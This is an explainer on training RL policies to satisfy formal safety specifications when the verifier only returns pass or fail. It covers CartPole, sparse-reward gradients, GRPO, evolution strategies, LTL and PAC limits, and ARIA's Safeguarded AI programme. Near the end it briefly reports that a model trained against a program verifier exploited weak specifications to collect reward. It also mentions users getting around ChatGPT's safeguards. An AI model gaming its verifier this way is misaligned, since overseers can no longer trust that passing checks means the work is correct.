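# Training AI policies to satisfy formal safety specifications when the verifier only says pass or fail

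## What it means to train a policy against a formal specification

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, picks its next action from what it observes. Engineers now mostly train neural networks to serve as policies, which encode the rule in thousands or millions of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what the agent must do or must never do. For example, a drone must stay out of a given volume of air, or a valve must close within ten seconds of an alarm. Training a policy against a formal specification means adjusting the network until a separate program, the verifier, can prove that the statement holds in every case that a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings allows.

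Training a policy against a formal specification draws on two fields. Reinforcement learning provides the training method. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and circuits, provides the specification and the proof. The two are hard to combine because a verifier often returns only "satisfied" or "violated", while training requires information about which small changes to the network would improve it.

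### CartPole, a small case with all the parts

In the CartPole task, a pole is hinged on top of a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments, includes a widely used version, and its *Cart Pole* page gives the rules. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. At the start of each episode, or run, Gymnasium draws each of the four state values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole leans by at most about three degrees. The episode ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when time runs out, which happens after 200 steps in the original version, used here, and 500 in the later one.

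The environment model is the set of equations that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Write it as a function $f$, and the policy as $\pi$. Together they form a closed loop:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) combines a neural network with the model of a motor-driven pendulum into one transition function before checking anything. CartPole's equations contain no randomness. If the policy contains none either, the start state determines everything that follows, so a question about the policy becomes a question about start states.

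The specification for the running case is: from every allowed start, the pole stays up for 200 steps. In symbols, with $S_0$ for the set of allowed starts,

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall t \in \{0,\dots,200\}:\ |\theta_t| \le 12^\circ \ \text{and}\ |x_t| \le 2.4$$

where $\theta_t$ is the pole's angle and $x_t$ the cart's position at step $t$. "Stays up" is shorthand, since running off the track counts as a failure too. *VESPA* (2026), a method for repairing policies that take the form of decision trees, treats both as failures in the same way.

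Researchers have formalized this requirement in different ways, so a cart-pole controller "verified" against one version has not been proven to satisfy the others. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) requires the pole to stay within a chosen angle and the cart within one unit of the centre forever, starting from a single state with the pole vertical. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) requires only that the pole be upright at the end of the horizon, so a pole that left the tolerance halfway through and came back would pass. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) covers ten steps and replaces the true equations with a linear approximation.

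### Average reward and every start

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent observes the state, acts, receives a number called the reward, and observes the new state, repeating this until the episode ends. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page shows the loop on CartPole in about a dozen lines of code. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. After many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy network's weights so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. The objective is to maximise the expected return, an average over the start states that the environment draws.

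CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200 steps, and Gymnasium sets the task's reward threshold at 195. Suppose a policy keeps the pole up for all 200 steps from 95 per cent of starts and drops it at step 100 from the other 5 per cent. Its average return is 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 100 = 195, so it reaches the threshold even though it violates the specification from 5 per cent of starts.

Raising the threshold to an average return of exactly 200 would nearly guarantee that a policy satisfies the specification, but two problems would remain. The smaller one is that Gymnasium also gives the reward for the step on which the pole falls, so a pole that crosses 12 degrees on exactly the 200th step still earns the full 200. The bigger one is that people can only estimate the expected return from samples. A policy that fails from one start in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the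 hundredth power) of getting through a hundred random episodes without a failure.

The average also depends on how often each starting state occurs. If the difficult ones become rarer, the average rises even though the policy has not changed. The specification contains only a set of starting states, with no frequencies, so a state that occurs once in a million episodes counts as much as any other. *VESPA* keeps the two quantities separate, perhaps for this reason. It replaces a cart-pole policy with a retrained one only if the verifier can prove the new policy safe to at least the same depth, and it reports the average return over 30 episodes as a secondary figure.

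### Never, and eventually

The CartPole specification is an invariance property: something bad never happens. With "Safe" for the set of acceptable states, it has two universal quantifiers, for all starts and for all times:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall t \le n:\ s_t \in \text{Safe}$$

A reachability property requires that something good happens eventually, here by step $n$. The second quantifier changes:

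$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \exists t \le n:\ s_t \in \text{Goal}$$

The standard example is MountainCar, in which a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to get out. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* checks whether a controller gets the car to the top within a fixed number of steps from every starting point in an interval. Temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually", lets engineers combine such requirements into longer specifications.

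Negating the two formulas shows what a failure looks like. To refute the invariance property one needs a start and a single moment at which the state is unsafe, and the run can stop there. To refute the reachability property one needs a start from which the goal is missing at every step up to $n$, so the run has to go to the very end. (Confusingly, "reachability analysis" is also the name of a technique for computing which states a system can get to, and people use it to check both kinds of property.)

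A finite check can prove that something never happens, even with no time limit. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) does this for a toy version of the video game Pong, where the paddle must never miss the ball. The proof uses a set of states from which play can begin, and shows that from any state in the set the game returns to the set within a bounded number of steps, without a miss on the way. It is enough to start with the ball heading down towards the paddle and show that it is heading up again within the bound, which is 40 steps with the paper's numbers. Since the game is then back in the starting set, the same proof applies again, and so on without end. The paper also discusses a proof that a cart-pole controller never lets the pole drop.

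### Verdicts, and what they are verdicts on

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and frames all its verification methods as ways to prove that, from every initial state in some set, the policy running in its environment produces only behaviour that satisfies the specification. A verifier is a program that attempts this proof and returns an answer, called the verdict. When the verdict is "violated", a good verifier also returns a counterexample, which is a specific initial state from which the policy breaks the specification. Some verifiers have a third possible verdict. The one in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* returns True, False or Unknown, where Unknown means that it reached its search limit before finding an answer.

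A falsifier looks only for counterexamples. Manganaris and colleagues point out that its task differs from verification by a single negation, since it must show that some initial state leads to behaviour that violates the specification. This is much easier than verification because the search can stop at the first counterexample instead of covering every case. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the policy from that state in the same model and watching the pole fall. If the falsifier finds none, the policy may be safe or the search may have been too short, and there is no way to tell which.

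A verifier is sound if it never passes a policy that violates the specification, and complete if it never fails a policy that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects every policy is sound and one that accepts every policy is complete. A safety claim requires soundness, so many practical tools give up completeness to keep it. They compute a region that contains every state the system could reach, plus some it could not, and do not pass the policy if that region overlaps the unsafe states.

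It is easy to slide from a verdict on one episode to a verdict on a policy. Run the policy from one start, look at the 200 states that follow, and the result is a verdict on that episode. It takes a fraction of a second and no proof. A verdict on the policy covers all starts at once. In CartPole one violated episode is enough to show that the policy violates the specification, but a satisfied episode settles the matter only for the start it began from, and there are far too many starts to run them all. (Where the environment is itself random, the specification usually becomes a bound on the probability of failure, and then even one bad episode need not settle anything.)

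*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* reports both test and proof results for a cart-pole experiment. Three networks were trained in different ways to imitate an expert controller, and each stayed safe in all 100 runs from randomly chosen starts. The experimenters also divided the set of starts into 160,000 small boxes and tried to prove safety for each box. The provably safe portion was 67 per cent for the network trained by imitation alone. The other two networks were also trained with a safety term computed by a verification-style analysis. Their provably safe portions were 62 per cent with an existing method of this kind and 78 per cent with the paper's own method.

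Nearly all of the remaining 22 per cent for that best network must come from the verifier's padding rather than from real failures. If 22 per cent of starts really led to a fall, the chance that 100 random starts would all miss them is about one in sixty billion. The network is therefore probably safe from almost every start, but the sampled runs are still compatible with a real failure in one start out of several hundred, and only a proof could exclude that.

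The difference between episode verdicts and policy verdicts causes problems throughout the field, because it is practical to collect many episode verdicts during training, but people ultimately want a policy verdict. The pass rate, which is the share of sampled attempts judged "satisfied", can be 100 per cent even when the policy violates its specification.

### Who wants policies trained this way

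Proven controllers have obvious uses in control engineering, but AI safety offers a more ambitious case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI systems should have to show a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; it plays the same role as the environment model of CartPole but is much larger. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

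They start from the weakness of testing. They note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 1 is ad hoc tests, and level 2 is a standardised set of tests, where an average CartPole score would belong. They consider guarantees strong from level 8 up. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that humans can read the proof.

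They also insist that a specification is not in general a reward function. It must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has nothing left to gain by optimizing further. For example, a CartPole policy satisfies its specification completely if it keeps the pole up from every starting state. An agent with an unbounded reward can't reach such a point because it can always gain more reward.

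One objection is that nobody can write down an accurate model of the world the way one can write down the equations of a cart. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For 200 steps and an error chance of one in a thousand, that is 82 per cent. But someone still has to know $\epsilon$, and it is hard to see how anyone would estimate it for a system that deals with people or markets. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a model good enough to plan one outcome might not cover every side effect, and humans might not be able to audit it.

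The definition does not specify how the AI system is produced, so any system qualifies if the verifier can establish the guarantee. The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to produce such systems. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), planned a "gatekeeper" with three AI components. One would help to write the world model and the specifications, and another would search for proofs. The third was a reinforcement learning loop that would turn a powerful general model into "a neural network with high verifiability". Dalrymple listed several methods for this loop, including using the verifier's counterexamples as extra training data. He also wanted a backup policy with stronger guarantees, to take over whenever the verifier could not verify the main one.

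ARIA never awarded the main grant for this machine-learning strand. The archive of calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records a plan to give £18m to one non-profit organisation. The call for full proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 25 June 2025, and by 28 November ARIA had stopped the selection. In the interview ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected, that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. His reasons concern timing and value for money. The team that was to attempt training for verifiability at scale never started, so the decision is not evidence that the approach fails.

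In the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18m into tools for modelling and proof, and adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he remains as technical advisor. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page puts the whole programme at £59m and lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22m. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Neural controllers remain within its scope, but the work now centres on AI agents that write software and hardware designs with proofs attached. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on such tasks, with a proof checker supplying the feedback. Such a proof can cover every input to a program the model has written, but as feedback on the model it covers only that one attempt.

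## Why a bare verdict gives a learner so little to go on

A verdict on a single attempt is the easiest kind of feedback to produce. Suppose CartPole gave no reward for individual steps. The agent would run for up to 200 steps, then receive 1 if the pole stayed up and 0 if it fell, whether it fell at step 3 or step 199.

### The gradient when the reward is 0 or 1

Reinforcement learning can use such a reward because it trains policies that are partly random. The network outputs a probability for "left" and one for "right", and the agent draws one of them. A small change to the weights then makes each possible run slightly more or less likely, even though the verdict on any given run stays the same. Write $\tau$ for a run, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability when the network has weights $\theta$, and $r(\tau)$ for its verdict. The expected reward is simply the pass rate:

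$$p(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

Differentiating it gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \,\right]$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make run $\tau$ more likely. The algorithm can compute this direction from the network alone, because the physics of the cart does not depend on the weights, and it needs no derivative of the verifier.

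Because $r(\tau)$ multiplies the whole gradient estimate, a failed run contributes nothing. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) shows that the estimate from a single attempt is zero with probability $1-p$ and very large otherwise. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that, in any one direction, the ratio of the average gradient to its typical size is at most $\sqrt{p}$. At a pass rate of 0.001, that limit is about 0.03, so the algorithm has to average over at least about 1,000 attempts before the signal is as large as the noise.

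Most algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. A fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the directions $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ average to zero over all runs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, makes $G$ attempts at the same task and uses their average verdict as the baseline. If 4 attempts out of 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every verdict equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the group leaves the network unchanged.

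*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) splits the gradient into a part from successful attempts and a part from failed ones. With $g_S$ and $g_F$ for the average directions over the two kinds of attempt, a little algebra turns the split into

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_S - g_F)$$

The learner improves by comparing what it did when it passed with what it did when it failed. If it always passes or always fails, it has no such comparison to learn from, and the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing, is zero.

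### How often a group contains both verdicts

At pass rate $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. A group of $G$ independent attempts is all passes with probability $p^G$ and all failures with probability $(1-p)^G$, so it contains both verdicts with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
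| 0.01 or 0.99 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, a group four times as large is about four times as likely to be mixed, but it also takes four times as many attempts. Bigger groups therefore don't save attempts when passes are very rare. Trainers can also discard uniform groups and sample again until they get a mixed one, but they still have to wait for the first pass. At a pass rate of 0.001 and groups of 16, that takes 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 attempts.

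Pass rates are often very low when specifications are long. If a task has four stages and an untrained policy gets through each with probability 0.1, it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan (2023) lists rewards that arrive only at the end of a task as one reason the number of samples existing algorithms need rises rapidly as the specification grows.

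The table also understates the problem, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a policy always fails half the tasks and always passes the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5, but no group ever contains both passes and failures. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a language model learning to solve grade-school mathematics problems. At the start of training with groups of two, the model always failed on 57.5 per cent of the problems and always passed on 22.5 per cent. Ninety per cent of groups were uniform, compared with the 56 per cent expected from the average pass rate alone. In a later run with groups of four, 69 per cent of the 800 groups they logged were uniform.

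Learning stalls at high pass rates for the same mathematical reason as at low ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves that the size of the gradient is at most a constant times $1-p_o$, where $p_o$ is the probability of any one outcome. The gradient therefore goes to zero as the policy approaches always passing or always failing. Stalling at a 99.9 per cent pass rate is fine for most purposes, but it is a serious problem for a safety specification because the rare failures that remain are still violations.

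### A verdict on the whole policy

Suppose a verifier checks all the starts at once and returns one verdict on the policy, $V(\theta)$, which is 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated. If the pole falls well past 12 degrees from some start, changing one weight by a millionth won't prevent the failure, so $V$ stays at 0. If every run stays comfortably inside the limits, the same change won't cause a failure, so $V$ stays at 1. $V$ is therefore a step function of the weights. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary between passing and failing weights, where $V$ jumps.

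The policy gradient avoided this problem for episodes because the agent's random actions made the pass rate a smooth function of the weights. A verdict that covers every case is fully determined by the weights, so the randomness has to go into the weights themselves.

The simplest way to find a passing policy is random search, which draws sets of weights at random and submits each to the verifier until one passes. If a fraction $\rho$ of the draws would pass, this takes $1/\rho$ verdicts on average. Failures can't guide later draws, because every failing policy gets the same 0 no matter how close it was to passing. Random search may be feasible for a linear CartPole policy, which has only four weights, but it usually isn't for a network with thousands.

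Evolution strategies use the perturbations more cleverly. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) describes the general idea as black-box optimization: perturb the policy's weights at random, observe the rewards, and move towards what worked, with no derivatives of the environment. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) gives the usual recipe for the perturbations. The algorithm draws $N$ random vectors $\epsilon_i$ from a normal distribution, scales them by a number $\sigma$ and adds each to the current weights. In place of $V$, it then climbs the smoothed function

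$$V_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[V(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

which is the chance that a randomly perturbed copy of the policy passes. This function does have a slope, and verdicts are enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla V_\sigma(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The estimate averages the perturbations that passed. If none passed, it is zero, as it is for a group of failed episodes. Many implementations compare perturbations in pairs, and a pair with equal rewards cancels out. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates how many perturbations these methods need to expect at least one pair with different rewards. One pair is enough with a finely graded reward, but a binary reward can require many. Raising the learning rate does not help when the estimate is zero,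 because the update is still zero.

A larger $\sigma$ reaches more distant policies, so it finds passes more often, but it also blurs the function more. A policy that maximizes $V_\sigma$ has many neighbours that pass, but it may itself fail, so it still needs to be checked separately.

Estimating the slope also gets harder as the number of weights grows. Even for a perfectly smooth score, the slope estimated from $N$ perturbations of $d$ weights has a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$ with the true slope, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. With 100 perturbations of a 10,000-weight network, the cosine is about 0.1. Each perturbation also needs its own verdict on a whole policy, which can take a lot of computation. In the cart-pole experiment that divided the starting states into 160,000 boxes, one such verdict would take up to 160,000 separate proof attempts.

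*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) shows that evolution strategies can still improve models that start with very low scores. The method raised one language model from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent on Sudoku and another from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. But a model that attempts many puzzles can get a graded score even if each puzzle is pass or fail, whereas a single verdict on a whole policy provides no graded score.

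Information theory gives a limit that applies to every method. A verdict that comes out "satisfied" with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.5$ this is one full bit, and at $p = 0.001$ it is about 0.011 bits. Singling out one policy among a million takes 20 bits, so at that pass rate it would take at least 1,750 verdicts, however clever the algorithm. A counterexample that gives the cart's four state values to three digits each can carry up to 40 bits by itself. (Dana Angluin's bounds on learning from queries, which come up with the counterexample loop, show how much such an answer can save.)

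### Experiments with rare passes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when the pass rate is effectively zero. They gave a language model with 1.5 billion parameters the list of connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches leave a central node. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, with ten branches of length ten, it never found the path.

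Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods: plain group-based reinforcement learning, two methods that give credit to individual reasoning steps, and one that rewards getting at least one success in several attempts. With all four, the model learned an easy version of the task with three branches of length three, where its success rate started at about 20 per cent. On the hard version, the model received no reward with any method, even though they ran the two step-by-step methods about five times longer than the others.

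Scoring individual steps didn't help. These methods judge a step by finishing the attempt many times from that point and counting the successes. The scores therefore depend on the same pass-or-fail verdicts, and if every continuation fails, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh also let stronger models finish the attempts, which gave at least half of the steps a non-zero score. The learner still failed, and often began repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the learner.

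Changing the tasks worked. When half the training examples were graphs with five branches of length five, the same plain algorithm eventually solved the hard graphs too. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to try two branches and then stop. With five branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Both times, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had mastered only the easy half of the data. This is one small model on one artificial task, but it's good evidence that easy examples have to exercise the skill that the hard ones need.

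Nie and colleagues studied a less extreme case, where passes occur but most groups are all passes or all failures. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems for 200 steps with groups of four, and repeated each experiment with seven random seeds. The untrained model scored 25.5 per cent on the test set. Training with the group average as the baseline raised the score to 28.4 per cent. Training with a fixed reference instead, so that every pass counts +1 and every failure −1, raised it to 73.8 per cent. With groups of eight, the group-average method reached 81.7 per cent, and the fixed reference reached 85.8 per cent over five seeds.

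With the fixed reference, the model still learns from groups in which every attempt failed, because training makes each failed attempt less likely. This shifts probability to other attempts, and Nie and colleagues prove that on average the shift raises the pass rate $p$, with a strength of $(1-p)^{G-1}$ times $\nabla p$. Since $\nabla p$ is proportional to $p$, there is nothing to gain where the model never succeeds. Their weakest model started and finished at 17.4 per cent.

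I'd be misleading to read the 45-point gap as 45 points of mathematical skill.

In the paper's repeated-sampling test, the untrained model scored 81.4 per cent on 200 of the questions when answers could run to 512 tokens (word fragments), whereas training capped them at 256. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in a length and format that the checker accepts. The fixed reference also lost its advantage on a harder set of problems with groups of eight, where it scored 29.3 per cent against 32.3 per cent for the group average.

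Not everyone agrees that rare rewards are the main obstacle. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach a target, with 30 runs per setting. One reward was based on the distance to the target at every step, and another gave −1 per step until the arm arrived, with no information about direction. Policies learned faster with the distance reward, but those trained with the −1 reward ended up reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. The −1 reward is somewhat more informative than a pass/fail verdict, since its total reflects how long the arm took.

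It also worked only when the untrained policy reached the target often enough by accident. Vasan and colleagues judged an average of ten hits in 20,000 steps to be enough, and used that rule to train four real robots from camera images within two to three hours each. This fits the mathematics above quite well, since a sparse reward is workable once the learner sees some successes.

A learner can find a success and still fail to retain it. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, separated finding from retaining using DeepSea, a grid world in which only a long unbroken series of correct moves reaches the reward. At depth 12, A2C, a standard algorithm, found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 0.889. At depth 14, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final aggregate success rate was zero. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization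 the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, raises the same issue and notes that a deep network also has to compress the experience it collects.

A policy can lose a signal it once had. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidders for repeated auctions, where the reward jumps at the threshold between losing and winning. Some policies improved substantially, then drifted to bids that earned almost nothing and rarely sampled a winning bid after that. Controlling the size of updates helped the plain policy gradient keep learning, but some runs that also used learned value estimates still collapsed. Near one collapse, those estimates ranked the actions on either side of the threshold in the wrong order.

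One result with a proof checker is also encouraging. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) raised a model's average program-verifier reward from 0.022 to 0.581 and concluded that the reward "was not too sparse to train on". However, the reward included 0.1 for code that only compiled, and the model exploited weak specifications.

### Finding out what is wrong with a run

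The average reward can't distinguish these cases, so a trainer should log the number of passes in each group and the pass rate of each task, and count all-fail and all-pass groups separately.

| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No passes at all | The task is out of reach, or the checker rejects everything | Test the checker with a known good solution, then add easier tasks or partial credit |
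| Some passes, but most groups all-fail | Groups are too small for the pass rate | Larger groups, resampling or a fixed reference |
| A middling average, but few mixed groups | Tasks are either solved or hopeless | Tasks of intermediate difficulty |
| Most groups all-pass | The remaining failures are too rare to sample | A search for counterexamples, and training on them |
| Many mixed groups, but a flat or falling pass rate | The updates waste or destroy the signal | Smaller updates, better value estimates |

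When a run produces no passes, it makes sense to look for a fault in the setup before trying a new algorithm. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends first checking the variance within groups and the code that extracts the answer from the model's output. A correct answer that the extraction code misreads gets the same 0 as a wrong one. For control tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a hand-written expert can solve the task. If the expert passes and the random policy never does, the learner needs help reaching its first success. *DISCOVER* (2025) provides such help by automatically choosing a curriculum of intermediate goals, and its agents solved substantially harder robot movement and manipulation tasks than earlier exploration methods did.

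When passes do occur, trainers can waste fewer attempts in several ways. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys these methods, which include resampling groups in which every attempt got the same verdict, predicting which tasks will be uninformative and skipping them, and shifting effort between tasks according to how much the policy is improving on each. These methods make better use of the available signal, but they can't create one for a task the policy never solves.

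A safety filter can cause a failure that none of these counts explains. If it replaces every risky action with the same safe one, the policy may propose many different actions while the cart executes only one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the distance between the proposed and executed actions. If that distance is large and the executed actions hardly vary, the agent isn't exploring, and the remedy is to loosen the filter in simulation or start from states where it intervenes less.

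When the verifier judges whole policies, the most useful measure to track is the share of perturbed copies that pass. If that share stays at zero, a larger $\sigma$ is worth trying, but for a big network it usually works better to use a score that differs between failing policies.

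## Writing the specification so that partial progress counts

The specification is a good starting point for a score that differs between failing policies. A requirement such as "reach the charger, then the door, and stay off the stairs" has several parts, so a program can work out how many of them a failed run satisfied and how narrowly it missed the others. The program can do this only if the requirement is written in a language with a fixed grammar.

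### Linear temporal logic

Specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying how programs should behave. An LTL formula describes a run. It is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single state, such as "the pole is up". Formulas combine propositions using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators about time: X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("now and at every later step") and U ("until"). In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write CartPole as G *up* and MountainCar as F *goal*. Swinging a pendulum upright is F G *up*, which means that the pendulum eventually stays up for good.

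Longer requirements take a little more care. "Visit A, then B, and never enter C" becomes

$$F(A \land F\,B) \land G\,\neg C$$

The inner F B applies from the step at which the robot is at A, so the robot has to be at B at that step or later. The formula allows the robot to pass through B on the way to A, but that visit doesn't satisfy F B. An engineer who wants to forbid such visits has to add a clause.

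For a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the formula

$$(\neg p)\ U\ (p \land X\,G\,\neg p)$$

There is no visit until the first one, and from the next step on there is never another.

Brackets are easy to get wrong. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never visit a conference room while it is occupied, written as G(*busy* ⇒ ¬*room*). Without the brackets, G by the usual convention applies only to *busy*, so the formula requires only that the robot is not in the room at the first step if the room is busy forever.

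### What a learner can guarantee from samples

Some formulas are much harder to learn than others, depending on how much of a run it takes to settle the verdict. A formula is finitary if its verdict can no longer change after some fixed number of steps. The 200-step CartPole specification is finitary. G *up* is not, because a pole that has stayed up for a million steps can still fall. F *goal* is not finitary either, because a car that has not reached the goal may still get there.

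Yang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can learn an LTL formula with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary. For this guarantee, the user picks two small numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same limit must hold in every environment.

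The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, the agent starts in a state $g$ with two actions and wants to reach a state $h$. In the first environment, action 1 leads to $h$ with a small probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a dead end $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$. In the second environment the two actions are swapped. For any policy, the chances of reaching $h$ in the two environments add up to one, so no policy does well in both. Until the learner has seen the agent leave $g$ at least once, its data fit both environments equally well and it can only guess. The number of samples $N$ must therefore satisfy

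$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The learner doesn't know $p$, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

Relabelling the states extends the argument to other formulas. For G *up*, the pole is up in $g$ and $h$ and down in $q$, and the learner faces the same choice. Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has the kind of run this argument relies on, where a later event can still reverse the verdict no matter how long the run has lasted. They also tried existing algorithms on the two environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed to find a near-best policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as $p$ fell.

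Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, which require that something never happen. They attribute this to the specification's sensitivity to estimation errors. However small the error in a learner's estimate of the transition probabilities, the best policy in the estimated environment can have no chance of staying safe in the real one.

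The theorem applies only to learners that know the environment solely from samples and must succeed with one sample budget in every environment. When the environment is a finite model with known probabilities, algorithms can compute the best policy for any LTL formula. The Pong proof described earlier similarly covers unlimited play because the verifier worked from the game's equations. So G *up* is a reasonable specification, but the assurance has to come from the verifier's model rather than the learner's experience.

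Partial knowledge can also be enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes that the learner knows the "recurrence time" $T$, which is roughly the number of steps a run needs to settle into the states it will keep visiting forever and visit each of them twice. The algorithm builds its own model of the environment and treats every action it has tried too rarely as if it led straight to success, so the best policy in this model tries those actions. The algorithm runs that policy for $T$ steps, updates the model and repeats until the policy can no longer reach any such action within $T$ steps.

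If $T$ is unknown, the smallest non-zero transition probability gives an upper bound on it, but the bound is very loose. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about 600 billion steps.

### What a time limit or a discount gives up

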